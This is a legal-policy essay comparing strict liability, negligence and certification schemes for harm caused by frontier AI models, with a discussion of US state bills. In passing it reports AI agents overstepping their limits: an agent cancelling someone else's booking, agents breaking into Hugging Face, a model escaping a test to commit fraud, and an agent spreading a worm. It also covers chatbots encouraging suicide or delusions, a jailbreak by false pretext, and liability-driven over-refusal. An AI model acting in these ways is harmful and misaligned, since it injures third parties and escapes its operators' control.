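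The drafters also wanted to stop labs from passing liability to their customers. The Institute says that labs use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller businesses with little ability to test or repair the underlying model. The bill therefore voids any contract that requires anyone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer (cover what it owes) for liability under the Act. Labs could still share the cost among themselves. Read literally, the clause would also void a lab's liability insurance, since an insurer is an outside party that agrees to indemnify the lab. This is presumably a drafting error, but it is important to correct because the bill is meant to ensure that labs can pay for enormous losses.

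Under the bill, a lab's terms of service could not limit its liability or force victims into arbitration. The ban on forced arbitration might not protect users who had accepted an arbitration clause, because the Supreme Court's 2011 decision for AT&T rested on a federal statute that overrides state law.

### Harm below the threshold

None of the incidents described so far would clearly trigger the bill. The gym booking and the intrusion at Hugging Face caused far less than $1bn in property damage. They would still fall under existing law, which in most cases means negligence.

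Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $2bn of property damage and a 10% chance of causing $500m. The expected harm is $20m from the larger accident and $50m from the smaller one. The bill would make the lab strictly liable for the larger accident, but a lab that had taken reasonable care would still owe nothing for the smaller one. If the two accidents have the same cause, this gap may not matter much, because a precaution against the larger would also prevent the smaller. If they have different causes, most of the expected harm remains outside the strict liability rule.

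Courts would also not interpret a rule limited to catastrophes until at least one of the thresholds had been met, so labs would have no earlier rulings to learn from. The Institute's companion bill, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would designate frontier models as products and list factors for deciding whether one is defective. That could help people with smaller losses, but they would have to prove a defect, which the Institute calls a significant hurdle.

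### Bills in the states

Rhode Island considered a version of strict liability with no catastrophe threshold, in a Senate bill that Weil helped to design and a House counterpart. The House bill, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100m, as well as large modifications of them. Developers would have been strictly liable for injuries to non-users if the model did something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a human adult had done it, and if neither the user nor any business that had modified the model intended or could reasonably have anticipated the conduct.

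The rule is therefore closer to an employer's liability for employees than to liability for blasting. The developer is liable regardless of its own care, but only if the model behaved badly by human standards. Because some torts depend on a person's state of mind, the bill required courts to presume that a model had whatever state of mind they would infer in a human who acted the same way. The developer could escape liability by proving either that the model had met the standard of care for humans doing the same job, or that it had merely failed to perform as well as expected, in a way that would not be wrongful in a human.

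The bill would have resolved Weil's identity thief case. The stranger at the gym would probably still have recovered nothing, because the bill covered only the kinds of harm that support an ordinary negligence claim. The patient whose scan was delayed could have claimed damages without proving that the lab was careless, if a human who cancelled her booking would have committed a tort.

In the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025), Senator Victoria Gu, a sponsor, described the bill as narrowly focused on accidental harm that the user never intended. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025) objected that a model's original developer has little or no visibility into or control over how a deployer uses it. The bill partly met this objection by sparing the developer when the deployer should have foreseen the problem, but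 it left the developer liable when nobody could have foreseen it. FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025) shows that on 18 March 2025 a Senate committee recommended holding the bill for further study, and the bill went no further.

In February 2026 representatives introduced a successor, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026). It was broader in that it applied to models of any size and let users sue as well as non-users. But it made the two defences absolute, so they would also defeat claims under existing law. Suppose a developer skipped an inexpensive test, and its driving system then hit a cyclist whom a reasonably careful human driver would also have hit. The cyclist could sue the developer under existing law for skipping the test, but the 2026 bill would bar her claim, leaving her worse off than if there were no strict liability bill. In March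 this bill was also held for further study, according to BillTrack50.

New York has a bill similar to Rhode Island's first one. BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025) describes strict liability for developers of large models that injure non-users, and shows the bill back in committee in January 2026. New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607, introduced in October, would instead make chatbot providers liable for any injury their chatbots cause to users, even if the providers took all reasonable care. The National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* warns that "provider" could include an ordinary business with a customer-service chatbot on its website. Giella (2026) reported in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* that the bill was still before the Assembly's appropriations committee in mid-November.

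No state appears to have enacted strict liability for frontier labs. As of early August, Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed several new laws on AI developers, including New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, but their titles refer to safety, transparency and independent verification. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act on 7 October, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

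Opponents of state legislation worry about a patchwork of fifty different rules. Weil replies that strict liability avoids this problem because it doesn't require particular precautions, which could differ between states. That is true of a simple strict liability rule, but the actual bills differ over who can sue, how large the harm must be and which defences a lab can raise. A lab could take the same precautions everywhere and would still owe different amounts for the same accident in Providence and in Newark.

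## The case for negligence

Negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today, according to Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale. Most scholars who write about AI liability want to replace it, but he would keep it with two changes. His article is probably the most thorough defence of negligence for frontier models, though he also thinks that labs urgently need regulation. His main argument is that strict liability would make a lab pay for all the harm its model causes while other people keep much of the benefit, so the lab would hold back uses of the model that do more good than harm.

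### Misuse by other people

Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and steals the money. He also imagines a model that makes email so easy to send that a criminal can spread malware to many more computers. In both cases there would have been less harm without the model, so a general rule of strict liability would make the lab pay. He thinks virtually all courts would reject that result. Good teaching and efficient email are useful to almost everyone, and neither lab was careless.

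In another of his cases, a lab gives a university a copy of its model. The university carelessly trains it further to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. Perhaps the university should pay damages. But if the lab also had to pay, even though it had no reason to expect the carelessness, it would be less willing to share its models with universities.

The problem is worse for general-purpose models than for narrow ones. A system that drives a car can go wrong in a limited number of ways, but people can misuse a general-purpose model in almost any field. That makes the harm hard for its developer to foresee and for an insurer to price. California's supreme court gave a similar reason in 2012 for protecting companies that had made pumps and valves for warships. The navy had used them with asbestos parts from other suppliers, and the court doubted that manufacturers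 could insure against the unknown dangers of every product that customers might combine with theirs.

Under negligence, labs would still have some responsibility for misuse of their models. Some people in the industry think labs should have none, which Ramakrishnan calls indefensible. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that designers should be responsible for foreseeable misuse, because a reasonable designer would know that some people will use a language model to defame others. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, points out that courts have sometimes treated hijacking as foreseeable too. He thinks a lab has a better excuse if someone else has retrained its model and it now behaves quite differently.

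### How the rule could change what a model says

Suppose a doctor asks a model about a patient's symptoms, and it suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis. The doctor relies on it and the patient dies. Ramakrishnan thinks it might be right to make the lab pay without proof of carelessness if the model had made up a medical fact. But good doctors also make plausible diagnoses that are wrong. A lab that had to pay every time its model made one would have a strong reason to stop the model from helping with diagnosis.

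Labs also have to decide how freely a model answers questions about safe and unsafe doses of common medicines. They can influence this, but not fully control it, through training examples and the written principles they use to shape the model's behaviour. Suppose people ask a model a million times a year how much of a common painkiller is safe. Each answer is worth $3 to the person asking, and the lab collects 10 cents of that. One answer in a million helps someone harm themselves, causing a loss of $1m, so each answer carries $1 of expected harm.

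Society gains $2 from the average answer, but under strict liability the lab loses 90 cents on each one, so it will train the model to refuse. Under negligence, a court that weighed the benefit against the risk would find the answer reasonable, so the lab would owe nothing and the model would answer.

The example works only if the lab can't charge for the answer. Users would rather pay $1.10 than go without something worth $3, and if every lab faced the same liability, the price could in principle rise that far. Customers value most products at more than they pay for them, which is not normally a reason to protect the seller from lawsuits. But labs usually sell access by the month or give it away, so they can't easily add a dollar to questions about painkillers alone. Refusing to answer loses them a little goodwill, which may be worth much less to them than the answer was to the user. Ramakrishnan's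 argument is stronger for benefits to non-customers, such as a hospital whose software becomes safer because researchers elsewhere used a model to find a flaw in it.

The rule could also affect which markets a lab enters. Some people who use consumer chatbots have mental-health problems, so a chatbot for the public probably carries more liability than an equally profitable service for businesses. Strict liability would give labs a reason to serve businesses instead. Ramakrishnan concedes that negligence reduces this problem but does not remove it.

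An old reply to this kind of argument comes from an 1880 English case, in which the court made the owner of a traction engine pay for a haystack that its sparks had burned. One of the judges said that an engine ought to be suppressed if it did not earn enough to pay for its damage. Ramakrishnan answers that a lab has many smaller decisions to make besides whether to stay in business. A profitable lab could pay for all the harm it caused and still train its model to say too little about medicines.

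Negligence can also discourage useful answers, because juries make mistakes and even a lab that wins has to pay its lawyers. Judges can limit this by dismissing a claim early, either because no reasonable jury could find a breach or because companies owe no duty in that whole category of case. Courts have held, for instance, that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers have valid driving licences, though it is foreseeable that some do not. Such rulings protect a lab only once there are enough of them for its lawyers to rely on.

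### Subsidies for the benefits

Shavell accepts that dangerous activities may have external benefits, but he thinks the right response in principle is to combine strict liability with a subsidy, so that a company pays for the harm it causes and receives money for the good it does. Weil makes the same argument about AI and suggests grants, tax credits and prizes.

Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not affect how a model answers a particular question. If the government gave the lab in the painkiller example $10m a year, the lab would still lose 90 cents on each answer, so it would take the money and train the model to refuse. It would let the model answer only if the government paid it more than 90 cents for each answer about painkillers. Questions about computer security or the symptoms of rare diseases would need different payments. He doubts that any legislature will create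 such a scheme, or that any agency could run it well. He thinks that until a legislature does, courts should choose a liability rule on the assumption that nobody will pay labs for the good they do.

This is convincing for individual answers but less so for whole models. In the earlier example, where a release brought $1m of gains to outsiders, a $1m prize for releasing the model would have solved the problem. The government would have had to estimate those gains, but a negligence court has to make a similar estimate when it decides whether a release was reasonable. The court's task is easier in one respect, because it only has to decide whether the benefits were larger than the risks, and only in the cases that reach it. To set a subsidy, the government has to put a figure on the benefits in advance.

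### Narrower forms of strict liability

Few advocates of strict liability want labs to pay for every harm. Some would limit the rule to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen. Ramakrishnan finds it hard to see where a court would draw the line. A model that can attack a power grid by itself would presumably count as abnormally dangerous, but he asks what a court should do about a model that can find flaws in sophisticated code, or one that can find flaws only in simple code. The first is more dangerous than the second and needs a better justification, but negligence already requires that kind of judgment.

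Even a model with a very dangerous ability may be worth releasing. If many attackers already have models that can find security flaws, releasing another may help defenders more than it helps attackers. Under strict liability, the lab would pay for the extra attacks and receive nothing for the ones its model prevented.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill avoids the problem of classifying abilities by basing liability on how much harm occurs. But it doesn't account for an AI model's benefits, because a lab would owe damages for a catastrophic attack even if its model had prevented several others.

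Ramakrishnan's best-known examples count against a very broad liability rule more than against the kind of bill that legislators have considered. Rhode Island's first bill, for example, excluded harm that the user intended, so it would not have made the lab liable in the case of the coding tutor. It also would not have made a lab liable for a model's plausible but wrong diagnosis, since a careful doctor might have made the same mistake. And because it protected only non-users, it didn't cover people who harmed themselves after asking about a medicine.

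He does object to rules that judge a model as if it were a person. Suppose a lab could keep criminals from using a model's hacking skills either by training the model to refuse suspicious requests or by checking users' identities before giving them access to a version that refuses less. The identity checks might work better. But if the lab is liable whenever the model itself behaves carelessly, it has a reason to choose the training, because only the training improves the model's conduct.

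### Conduct that product liability misses

Many American lawyers would treat AI models as products. Ramakrishnan thinks the case for this is weaker than it looks, mainly because product liability covers only products that a company sells or distributes commercially, and a lab can cause harm in many other ways. The EU's directive has a similar limit.

If an employee steals a model's weights because the lab guarded them badly, and then uses the model to kill people, product liability doesn't apply because the lab hasn't sold anything, but negligence may. After a photo editor in Florida died of anthrax in 2001, his widow sued the federal government, alleging that the anthrax had come from one of its laboratories. Florida's supreme court held in 2008 that a laboratory handling such material has a duty to guard against theft and criminal misuse.

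The same gap appears when a lab moves weights or lends them to someone. OpenAI staff, accompanied by armed guards, have carried one model's weights to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases. If a lab lost weights on such a journey, or gave a copy to an outside tester without checking who worked there, a victim would have to rely on negligence. The same would probably be true if the lab had published the weights for non-commercial reasons.

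The most important gap in product liability may be a lab's own use of its models. In Ramakrishnan's example, a lab uses an unreleased model as a sales agent on internet forums. The model encourages a man's delusions about his brother, and the man attacks the brother. The brother has no product liability claim because the lab never distributed the model. OpenAI was also testing its agents internally when they broke into Hugging Face.

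Product liability also focuses a jury on the product when the fault may lie elsewhere. A lab might hire too few people to review suspicious use of its model, so that nobody notices a criminal planning an attack. The model's design may be sound. Negligence fits this case much better. Under California's standard instructions, jurors applying one test of design defects consider the cost of a safer alternative, while jurors deciding negligence consider what a reasonably careful person would have done.

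Another difficulty is that product liability grew out of concern for consumers. A bomb made from fertiliser killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995. When victims sued the manufacturer, a federal appeals court rejected their product claim partly because they couldn't show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. A frontier model could similarly meet its users' expectations while endangering everybody else.

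Plaintiffs can still use product liability where it applies, and in many states they can sue for a defective product and for negligence in the same case. Ramakrishnan accepts this, but he worries that talk of design would also influence how jurors think about negligence. The gaps in product liability are a good reason not to replace negligence with it, but a weaker reason to deny plaintiffs the choice.

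### Reasonable care in a new industry

Negligence requires a court to decide what a reasonable lab would have done, which is hard when the industry is new and its methods change every few months. Choi describes the usual standard as requiring a developer to know what a reasonably prudent developer would know, so ignorance of a common technique is no excuse, even for a hobbyist. But a court would not expect a developer to use research so new that few people have put it into practice. This favors frontier labs, because they do much of that research themselves.

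An essay in the magazine Noema argues that labs could escape liability too easily. Suppose OpenAI did all the usual training and safety testing before releasing a model, and somebody then got past the safeguards and used the model to run an enormous internet scam. The essay argues that OpenAI would probably not be liable, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. This may be too pessimistic, because a jury that learned what the engineers knew could decide that a careful company would have limited access to the model. But the essay is right that the plaintiff would need to identify something the lab should have done differently.

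*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force in America because courts ask what was reasonable, not merely what was common. A plaintiff could therefore rely on a standard that most of the industry ignores. The most obvious example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Following such a framework would be evidence of care, but not conclusive evidence.

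Choi doubts that the NIST framework is precise enough. The framework lists broad aims such as safety, fairness and privacy, but leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to "human judgment". According to the framework, experts also don't agree on reliable ways to measure the risks. A lab could probably claim to have followed the framework after almost any amount of testing, and a plaintiff could probably dispute that.

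The labs' own safety documents are often more specific. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI said that GPT-4o had passed thorough testing before release, and cited its published safety scorecard. If the Raines can prove that OpenAI rushed the tests, a published commitment to careful testing would help their case more than OpenAI's. American courts often let jurors consider whether a company broke its own safety policy, but the policy doesn't by itself determine how much care the law requires.

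This gives labs a reason to make vague promises, which are harder to break. Recent laws in California and New York limit that option by requiring frontier labs to adopt and disclose safety protocols. The laws mostly let labs choose what the protocols contain, so a court would still have to decide whether a protocol was good enough.

Choi suggests that courts might instead judge AI developers by the customs of their field, as they judge doctors. A doctor is usually liable only if she departs from accepted practice, and where doctors disagree she may follow a minority view. This rule would spare jurors from choosing between experts on model testing, and it would require labs to explain in court what their accepted practices are. Some practices would still be plainly unacceptable, and Choi would like AI experts to list the worst ones, as the Federal Trade Commission and others have begun to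 do in computer security.

Choi also thinks a standard may emerge fairly quickly, because there are few developers and they use similar methods. But having so few developers is also a reason to be wary of relying on custom. Medicine has many doctors, most of whom gain nothing from other doctors' low standards, whereas if the custom of five competing AI companies defined reasonable care, all five could save money by doing less.

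Choi's position is more mixed than his essay's title suggests. He says fault should be the starting point for AI liability, but that strict liability remains the better choice for anyone who thinks AI isn't ready for public release. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, his longer article *AI Malpractice* concludes that strict liability is preferable in the near term. Negligence is more attractive to those who expect the field to agree soon on what careful development involves.

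### A wider duty of care

Ramakrishnan identifies two main weaknesses in negligence as courts now apply it. The first is that the duty of care doesn't cover some harms for which victims ought to have a remedy. Suppose a lab carelessly releases an AI sales agent that cheats a customer out of her savings. A human who did this would be liable for fraud, which covers purely financial losses because the wrongdoer acted deliberately. But the agent isn't legally a person, and the lab didn't intend to cheat anyone. The customer therefore has to sue for negligence, and the economic-loss rule will usually defeat her claim. A child who suffers severe distress after a chatbot talks to him in a sexual way may face a similar problem, because negligence covers purely emotional harm only in narrow circumstances.

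Ramakrishnan's solution is to borrow from the law on deliberate wrongs. A lab would have a duty to take care not to release an agent that does things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them. The customer could then claim her savings, but she would still have to prove that the lab had been careless. He also suggests basing the duty on what consumers and other people can clearly expect of a safe model.

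Ayres and Balkin reach a similar conclusion from the more general principle that nobody should owe less care because he uses an AI agent instead of a human one. Where liability depends on a wrongdoer's state of mind, they would have courts presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The people who design and use the program would then have to do so with reasonable care.

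In defamation cases, this would make labs easier to sue than people. An American politician who sues a newspaper must show that it knew a story was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Ayres and Balkin would let her sue a lab that had been careless in designing its model, because the higher standard exists to keep fear of lawsuits from silencing human speakers, and a program has no such fear. They compare the lab to the maker of a badly designed product. Its duties would include choosing training material carefully, filtering harmful output, testing the model and updating it as new problems appear. One might object that fear of lawsuits could still lead a lab to restrict what its model says.

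The wider duty would need some limit to replace the economic-loss rule. Fraud already has one, since the deceived person can sue but her landlord usually can't, even if she can no longer pay the rent. Criminal law does not provide such a convenient limit. An agent might deliberately spread a worm that shut down a payment system, which would be a crime if a human did it. Under the wider duty, the thousand shops in the earlier example might then all be able to claim, and a court would have to decide whether their suppliers could too.

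### Inferring carelessness from what a model does

The second weakness is that breach is hard to prove. If a chatbot encourages a child to kill himself, or agrees with a psychotic man that his mother is plotting to murder him and he then kills her, something has plainly gone wrong. Ramakrishnan expects the families in such cases to find evidence of carelessness eventually. But they would have to pay for lawyers and experts first, which might force them to accept a low settlement or prevent them from suing at all.

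He would let the jury infer carelessness from the model's behaviour, even if the family offered no other evidence of it. Courts have long allowed this for some accidents. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. She couldn't show what the bottler had done wrong, but California's supreme court allowed the jury to conclude that a careful bottler would not have sold a bottle that exploded.

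Ramakrishnan calls his version the behavioural malfunction doctrine. In its weaker form, a jury could find against the lab based on the malfunction alone but would not have to. In the stronger form, the lab would lose unless it persuaded the jury that it had taken reasonable care. Under either form, the lab would not be liable if the jury believed the lab had been careful.

Much depends on what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests asking whether the behaviour would be an intentional tort or a crime if a human did it, whether it broke clear expectations of safety, or whether it went against the developer's specific intentions. These tests can give different answers. Suppose somebody tricks a model into giving instructions for a chemical weapon by claiming to be working on a defence against it. A human who honestly believed the story might have committed no crime, so the first test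 might not be met. But the lab didn't want its model to give the instructions, so the third test would be met.

The third test could also discourage labs from writing down exactly how they want a model to behave. Ramakrishnan partly anticipates this by including intentions a careful developer would have had.

The doctrine assumes that careful labs rarely produce such malfunctions. He argues that a serious malfunction suggests the lab either skipped a precaution that would have revealed the danger or knew of the danger and released the model anyway. As with Lior's example of the car that runs a red light, the inference is weak if even careful labs can't prevent the behaviour.

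Ramakrishnan would probably reply that a lab can be careless in releasing a model it can't control. Pennsylvania's supreme court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. The ruling is less helpful for a model that is useful to almost everybody and dangerous to a few.

A lab might also argue that nobody could have foreseen what its model did. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, published in the *Journal of Tort Law*, argues that courts should not excuse a developer merely because the exact path to the injury was new or obscure. Choi agrees that it is enough that the lab could have foreseen the general kind of harm. Ramakrishnan looked for a case in which an AI developer had tried to excuse a model's dangerous behaviour as impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. In each case he did find, the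 developer said it had taken reasonable precautions.

### Proving that carelessness caused the harm

A plaintiff who proves breach must also prove that it caused her injury, which is difficult if the missing test would have caught only one dangerous flaw in five. Weil thinks this requirement will often defeat claims against AI developers, because nobody can trace how a missing test led to a particular sentence from a model.

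Ramakrishnan answers that judges often relax the requirement to prove causation once a plaintiff has shown carelessness. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a naval hospital gave a woman twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. It was hard to show that the excess, rather than the drug at a normal dose, had caused the disease. A federal appeals court upheld the award against the government. It reasoned that an overdose is careless because it makes such injuries more likely, so when such an injury follows, a court may infer that the overdose caused it.

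The same reasoning could apply to a lab's failure to test, since labs test models to prevent this kind of harm. But not every court is so lenient, and some may require stronger evidence where the missing precaution would have helped only one victim in five. The malfunction doctrine doesn't solve this problem, because it lets the jury infer breach but still requires the plaintiff to prove causation in the usual way.

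### How close this comes to strict liability

Ramakrishnan's two changes would help plaintiffs in some of his cases and make no difference in others. The table assumes that the strict liability rule covers every kind of loss.

| | Negligence today | Negligence with both changes | Strict liability for all harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding tutor's pupil becomes a thief | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Lab pays |
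| A plausible diagnosis turns out to be wrong | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Lab pays |
| A sales agent defrauds a customer | Usually nothing, even if the lab was careless | Lab pays if the jury finds or infers carelessness | Lab pays |
| A chatbot encourages a child's suicide | Lab pays if the family proves carelessness | Lab pays if the jury finds or infers carelessness | Lab pays |

The malfunction doctrine would make it cheaper to sue careless labs. In the earlier example, a lab under negligence skipped a worthwhile $2m test because victims claimed only 35% of their losses. Skipping the test added $5m of expected harm, so the lab would have run it if victims had claimed more than 40%. Sparing victims the cost of proving breach could easily raise the share above that level. In such cases, strict liability would lose most of its practical advantage.

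The doctrine affects careful labs differently. Suppose its stronger form applies, and juries wrongly refuse to believe a careful lab in 40% of cases. The lab then expects to pay $0.4m of the $1m of harm that remained after the test. It will release a model that earns more than $2.4m, compared with $2m under ordinary negligence and $3m under strict liability. The doctrine has closed 40% of the gap between ordinary negligence and strict liability, but it would close none of it if juries were always right.

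This is a problem for anyone who hopes the doctrine will combine the advantages of both rules. The more often careful labs have to pay, the more reason they have to hold back useful models, which is what Ramakrishnan wants to avoid. He thinks the danger is small because serious malfunctions usually indicate carelessness. His doctrine therefore works best for failures that good labs know how to prevent.

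Negligence works less well for precautions that nobody has invented. A lab that skipped promising safety research could defend itself by showing that it had used every method then available. Occasional mistakes by juries would give it some reason to fund the research, but a much weaker one than strict liability would. A plaintiff could instead argue that the release itself was careless. Causation would then be easier to prove, because the injury would not have happened without the release, but she would have to persuade a jury that the lab should have withheld a model that millions of people find useful.

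Ramakrishnan acknowledges that the doctrine also has a drawback. Plaintiffs who must prove carelessness have a reason to search a company's files, and what they find can embarrass the company or alert a regulator. They have less reason to search if they can win by proving only the malfunction. He thinks it would be unfair to make victims pay for these searches for everyone else's benefit. He also expects them to keep searching, because evidence of recklessness can lead to punitive damages.

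He does not rule out strict product liability for the most serious malfunctions. It would give victims more certainty, though he thinks negligence gives a lab a better reason to be careful when the possible harm is more than it could pay for. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would go further and apply negligence to some uses of AI and kinds of harm, and strict liability or product liability to others. A lab might then be strictly liable when its agent steals money but liable only for carelessness when its model suggests a wrong diagnosis. Since the same model can do both, courts would have to classify what it was doing before deciding which rule applied.

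## The case for standards and regulation instead of lawsuits

Under both negligence and strict liability, a court decides after an accident what a frontier lab owes. Some people want to rely less on courts, for two different reasons. Dean Ball and others expect lawsuits to slow a useful technology, so they would protect labs from many of them in exchange for oversight. Ramakrishnan and others doubt that the threat of lawsuits is enough, so they would keep liability but also have the law require labs to take precautions before anybody is hurt.

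### Suing a lab for what its users do

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that a lab should probably pay if its model escapes from a test and starts defrauding people. He objects to suits over misuse, in which someone uses a model to hurt another person, who then sues the developer.

Ball compares frontier AI to electricity and the telephone. Someone swindled by telephone can't sue the phone company, and it would make no sense to sue a power company because a customer misused electricity. The United States instead regulates many such industries heavily, because their services have too many uses for the companies to be liable for all of them, and AI may have even more. Liability for negligence depends partly on what a company could have foreseen, and Ball doubts that any misuse of human-level intelligence would count as unforeseeable.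 He imagines a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence, and asks whether the person selling the water should be liable for everything people then do with their minds.

The example of the spring works better against strict liability than against negligence. Under negligence, the seller would owe damages only if he had failed to take some reasonable precaution, and it is hard to think of one he could have taken. A frontier lab can take several, such as training a model to refuse to help with a cyber-attack, watching for customers who keep trying, and closing their accounts, whereas a phone company doesn't listen to calls. The comparison with utilities fits published weights better, because a lab can't supervise those after release. Ball worries that courts would treat this as a reason to find open developers at fault. A lab can always control a hosted model more tightly than a published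 one, so publishing might look careless whatever precautions the lab took.

Ball's practical objections apply to negligence too. Judges and juries with no particular expertise would write the first standards for frontier models, based on whichever cases happened to reach them. Plaintiffs also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Manus, an AI agent sold by a Chinese start-up, ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. Ball thinks Anthropic would have been by far the easiest target for anyone the agent harmed, however little it had to do with the harm. He adds that one bad ruling could set American labs back by months in their competition with China.

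### Protection in exchange for certification

Under Ball's proposal, a legislature (ideally Congress) would set up a commission of officials and outside experts. The commission would license private bodies that could show technical skill and independence from the industry, and each body would publish its own standards for safety and security. Participation would be voluntary. A lab that joined would choose one of these bodies, which would check the lab against its standards and audit it once a year. In return, the lab would be immune from tort claims over harm that other people caused by misusing its models.

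The immunity would not cover a lab's own use of its models, so Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI over the intrusion in July. It also would not cover claims under laws such as consumer-protection and civil-rights statutes, so states could still seek penalties from labs that deceive the public.

A lab could lose its protection in three ways. The immunity would not apply if the lab had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body could withdraw its certificate if the lab stopped meeting the standards. And if the body had been negligent, for instance by ignoring a lab's violations, the commission could revoke its licence, which would end the immunity of every lab it had certified. Ball includes this last penalty to stop labs from choosing the most lenient body, since a careful lab would not want to risk losing its immunity over a careless lab's violations.

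He would accept weaker versions. The immunity might apply only to accidents below some limit, such as $500m of property damage. Above that limit, a court could presume that a certified lab had taken reasonable care and let the victim try to prove otherwise. This presumption would be the reverse of the stronger form of Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine.

How well the exchange worked would depend on the standards. An example is the lab whose $2m test prevents $4m of expected harm, assuming all the harm comes from misuse. If the private body requires the test, the lab runs it without fearing that a jury will also demand a second, wasteful one, which is a better result than under negligence. If the body doesn't require the test, the lab has little legal reason to run it unless a court might call the omission gross negligence.

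The threat to revoke a body's licence may not be enough to keep standards high. If three of the leading labs used the same body, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits because of one lab's failure, so the commission might well hesitate. Ball calls the penalty a blunt instrument and expects the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. He also leaves open whether revocation would let people sue over harm that had already happened. If revocation applied only to later harm, the victims of the accident that revealed the bad standards still could not sue.

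Those victims could sue the person who misused the model, but criminals are often hard to find and rarely able to pay. Ball praises the federal programme that replaced most lawsuits over vaccine injuries with payments from a fund, but his own proposal doesn't include one.

Legislators would also have to define misuse. Someone who uses a model to write malware has plainly misused it. It is less clear whether Andrew misused the agent in the gym case, since he asked for a booking and the agent cancelled somebody else's. In the Raines' case, OpenAI has already pointed to its rule on use by minors. Ball is mainly concerned with harm to third parties, but a loosely written law might also protect a lab from claims by its own users.

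### Applications and small developers

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI research group Google Brain, opposes any liability for base models. In 2024 he argued against California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The governor vetoed it. Ng argued that the law should regulate applications, not the underlying technology. The same electric motor, he said, can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If motor makers had to pay for every harmful use, they would stop making motors or make them too weak to be useful.

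Ng's distinction works well for harm that depends on the setting. A hospital that uses a general-purpose model to calculate doses knows far more about its patients than the lab does, and can check the results. The distinction works less well when the model has a capability that is dangerous in any setting. A manufacturer can't build a motor that won't work in a bomb, but a lab can train a model to refuse to design one, and the business that builds an application may be unable to add that safeguard itself. Ng's rule would also protect labs less than it might appear to, because labs provide applications too, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

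Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, has different objections. According to Weil's reply to him, Frazier fears that differing state liability rules would hold back innovation and hurt smaller developers most, because they can least afford to keep up with dozens of laws. He also thinks it is too early to rely on tort law while norms about AI are still forming, and doubts that judges and state governments have the expertise to apply it consistently.

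The concern about small developers is a good reason to exempt them, as several bills do by covering only models that take an enormous amount of computation to train. It is little reason to protect frontier labs. A state that lacks the experts to judge a lawsuit probably also lacks the experts to write rules.

### Choosing between liability and regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell asked when a society should rely on lawsuits and when it should require precautions in advance. His answer depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

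Liability works better than regulation when companies know more than regulators about their risks and the cost of reducing them. A poorly informed regulator will require some precautions that aren't worthwhile and miss others that are. Frontier labs know far more than anyone else about their own models. But a government may know more about how a terrorist would make a pathogen, and it can compare findings from several labs. Ball notes that labs hesitate to share such findings with each other for fear of antitrust investigations, though he thinks they would be more willing to trust a private body with them than a regulator. The labs' knowledge is therefore a reason to rely on liability when the question is which safeguards a model needs, but less clearly so when the question is which dangers to test for.

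The second factor favours regulation when the harm could exceed what the company is worth. Suppose a $200m safeguard would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1tn disaster, preventing $1bn of expected harm. A lab worth $50bn can't lose more than $50bn, so the safeguard saves it only $50m in expected damages, and the lab will not pay $200m for that. A regulator can require the safeguard. This factor matters much less for ordinary accidents, because the largest labs can afford the damages.

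Companies may escape lawsuits because the harm is spread over too many people, appears years later or can't be traced. All of these are likely with AI, and the economic-loss rule blocks many other claims. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, concedes that false information spread during an election is unlikely to support a claim. He also describes a lab that reveals how it trained a model, which helps slower rivals catch up and pushes the leaders to hurry and take less care. Nobody could realistically sue the lab that revealed its methods for any harm that followed. He adds that many governments are immune from suit, and that officials respond more to politics than to damages. Shavell's third factor, the chance that the responsible party escapes suit, strongly favours regulation for harms like these.

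Liability usually costs less than regulation because courts act only after somebody is hurt, whereas a regulator has to inspect careful companies along with careless ones. But this advantage shrinks when there are only a handful of companies to inspect, and lawsuits are expensive once they begin. Ball reports that victims receive roughly half the money awarded in tort cases, compared with an estimated 85% in the vaccine programme.

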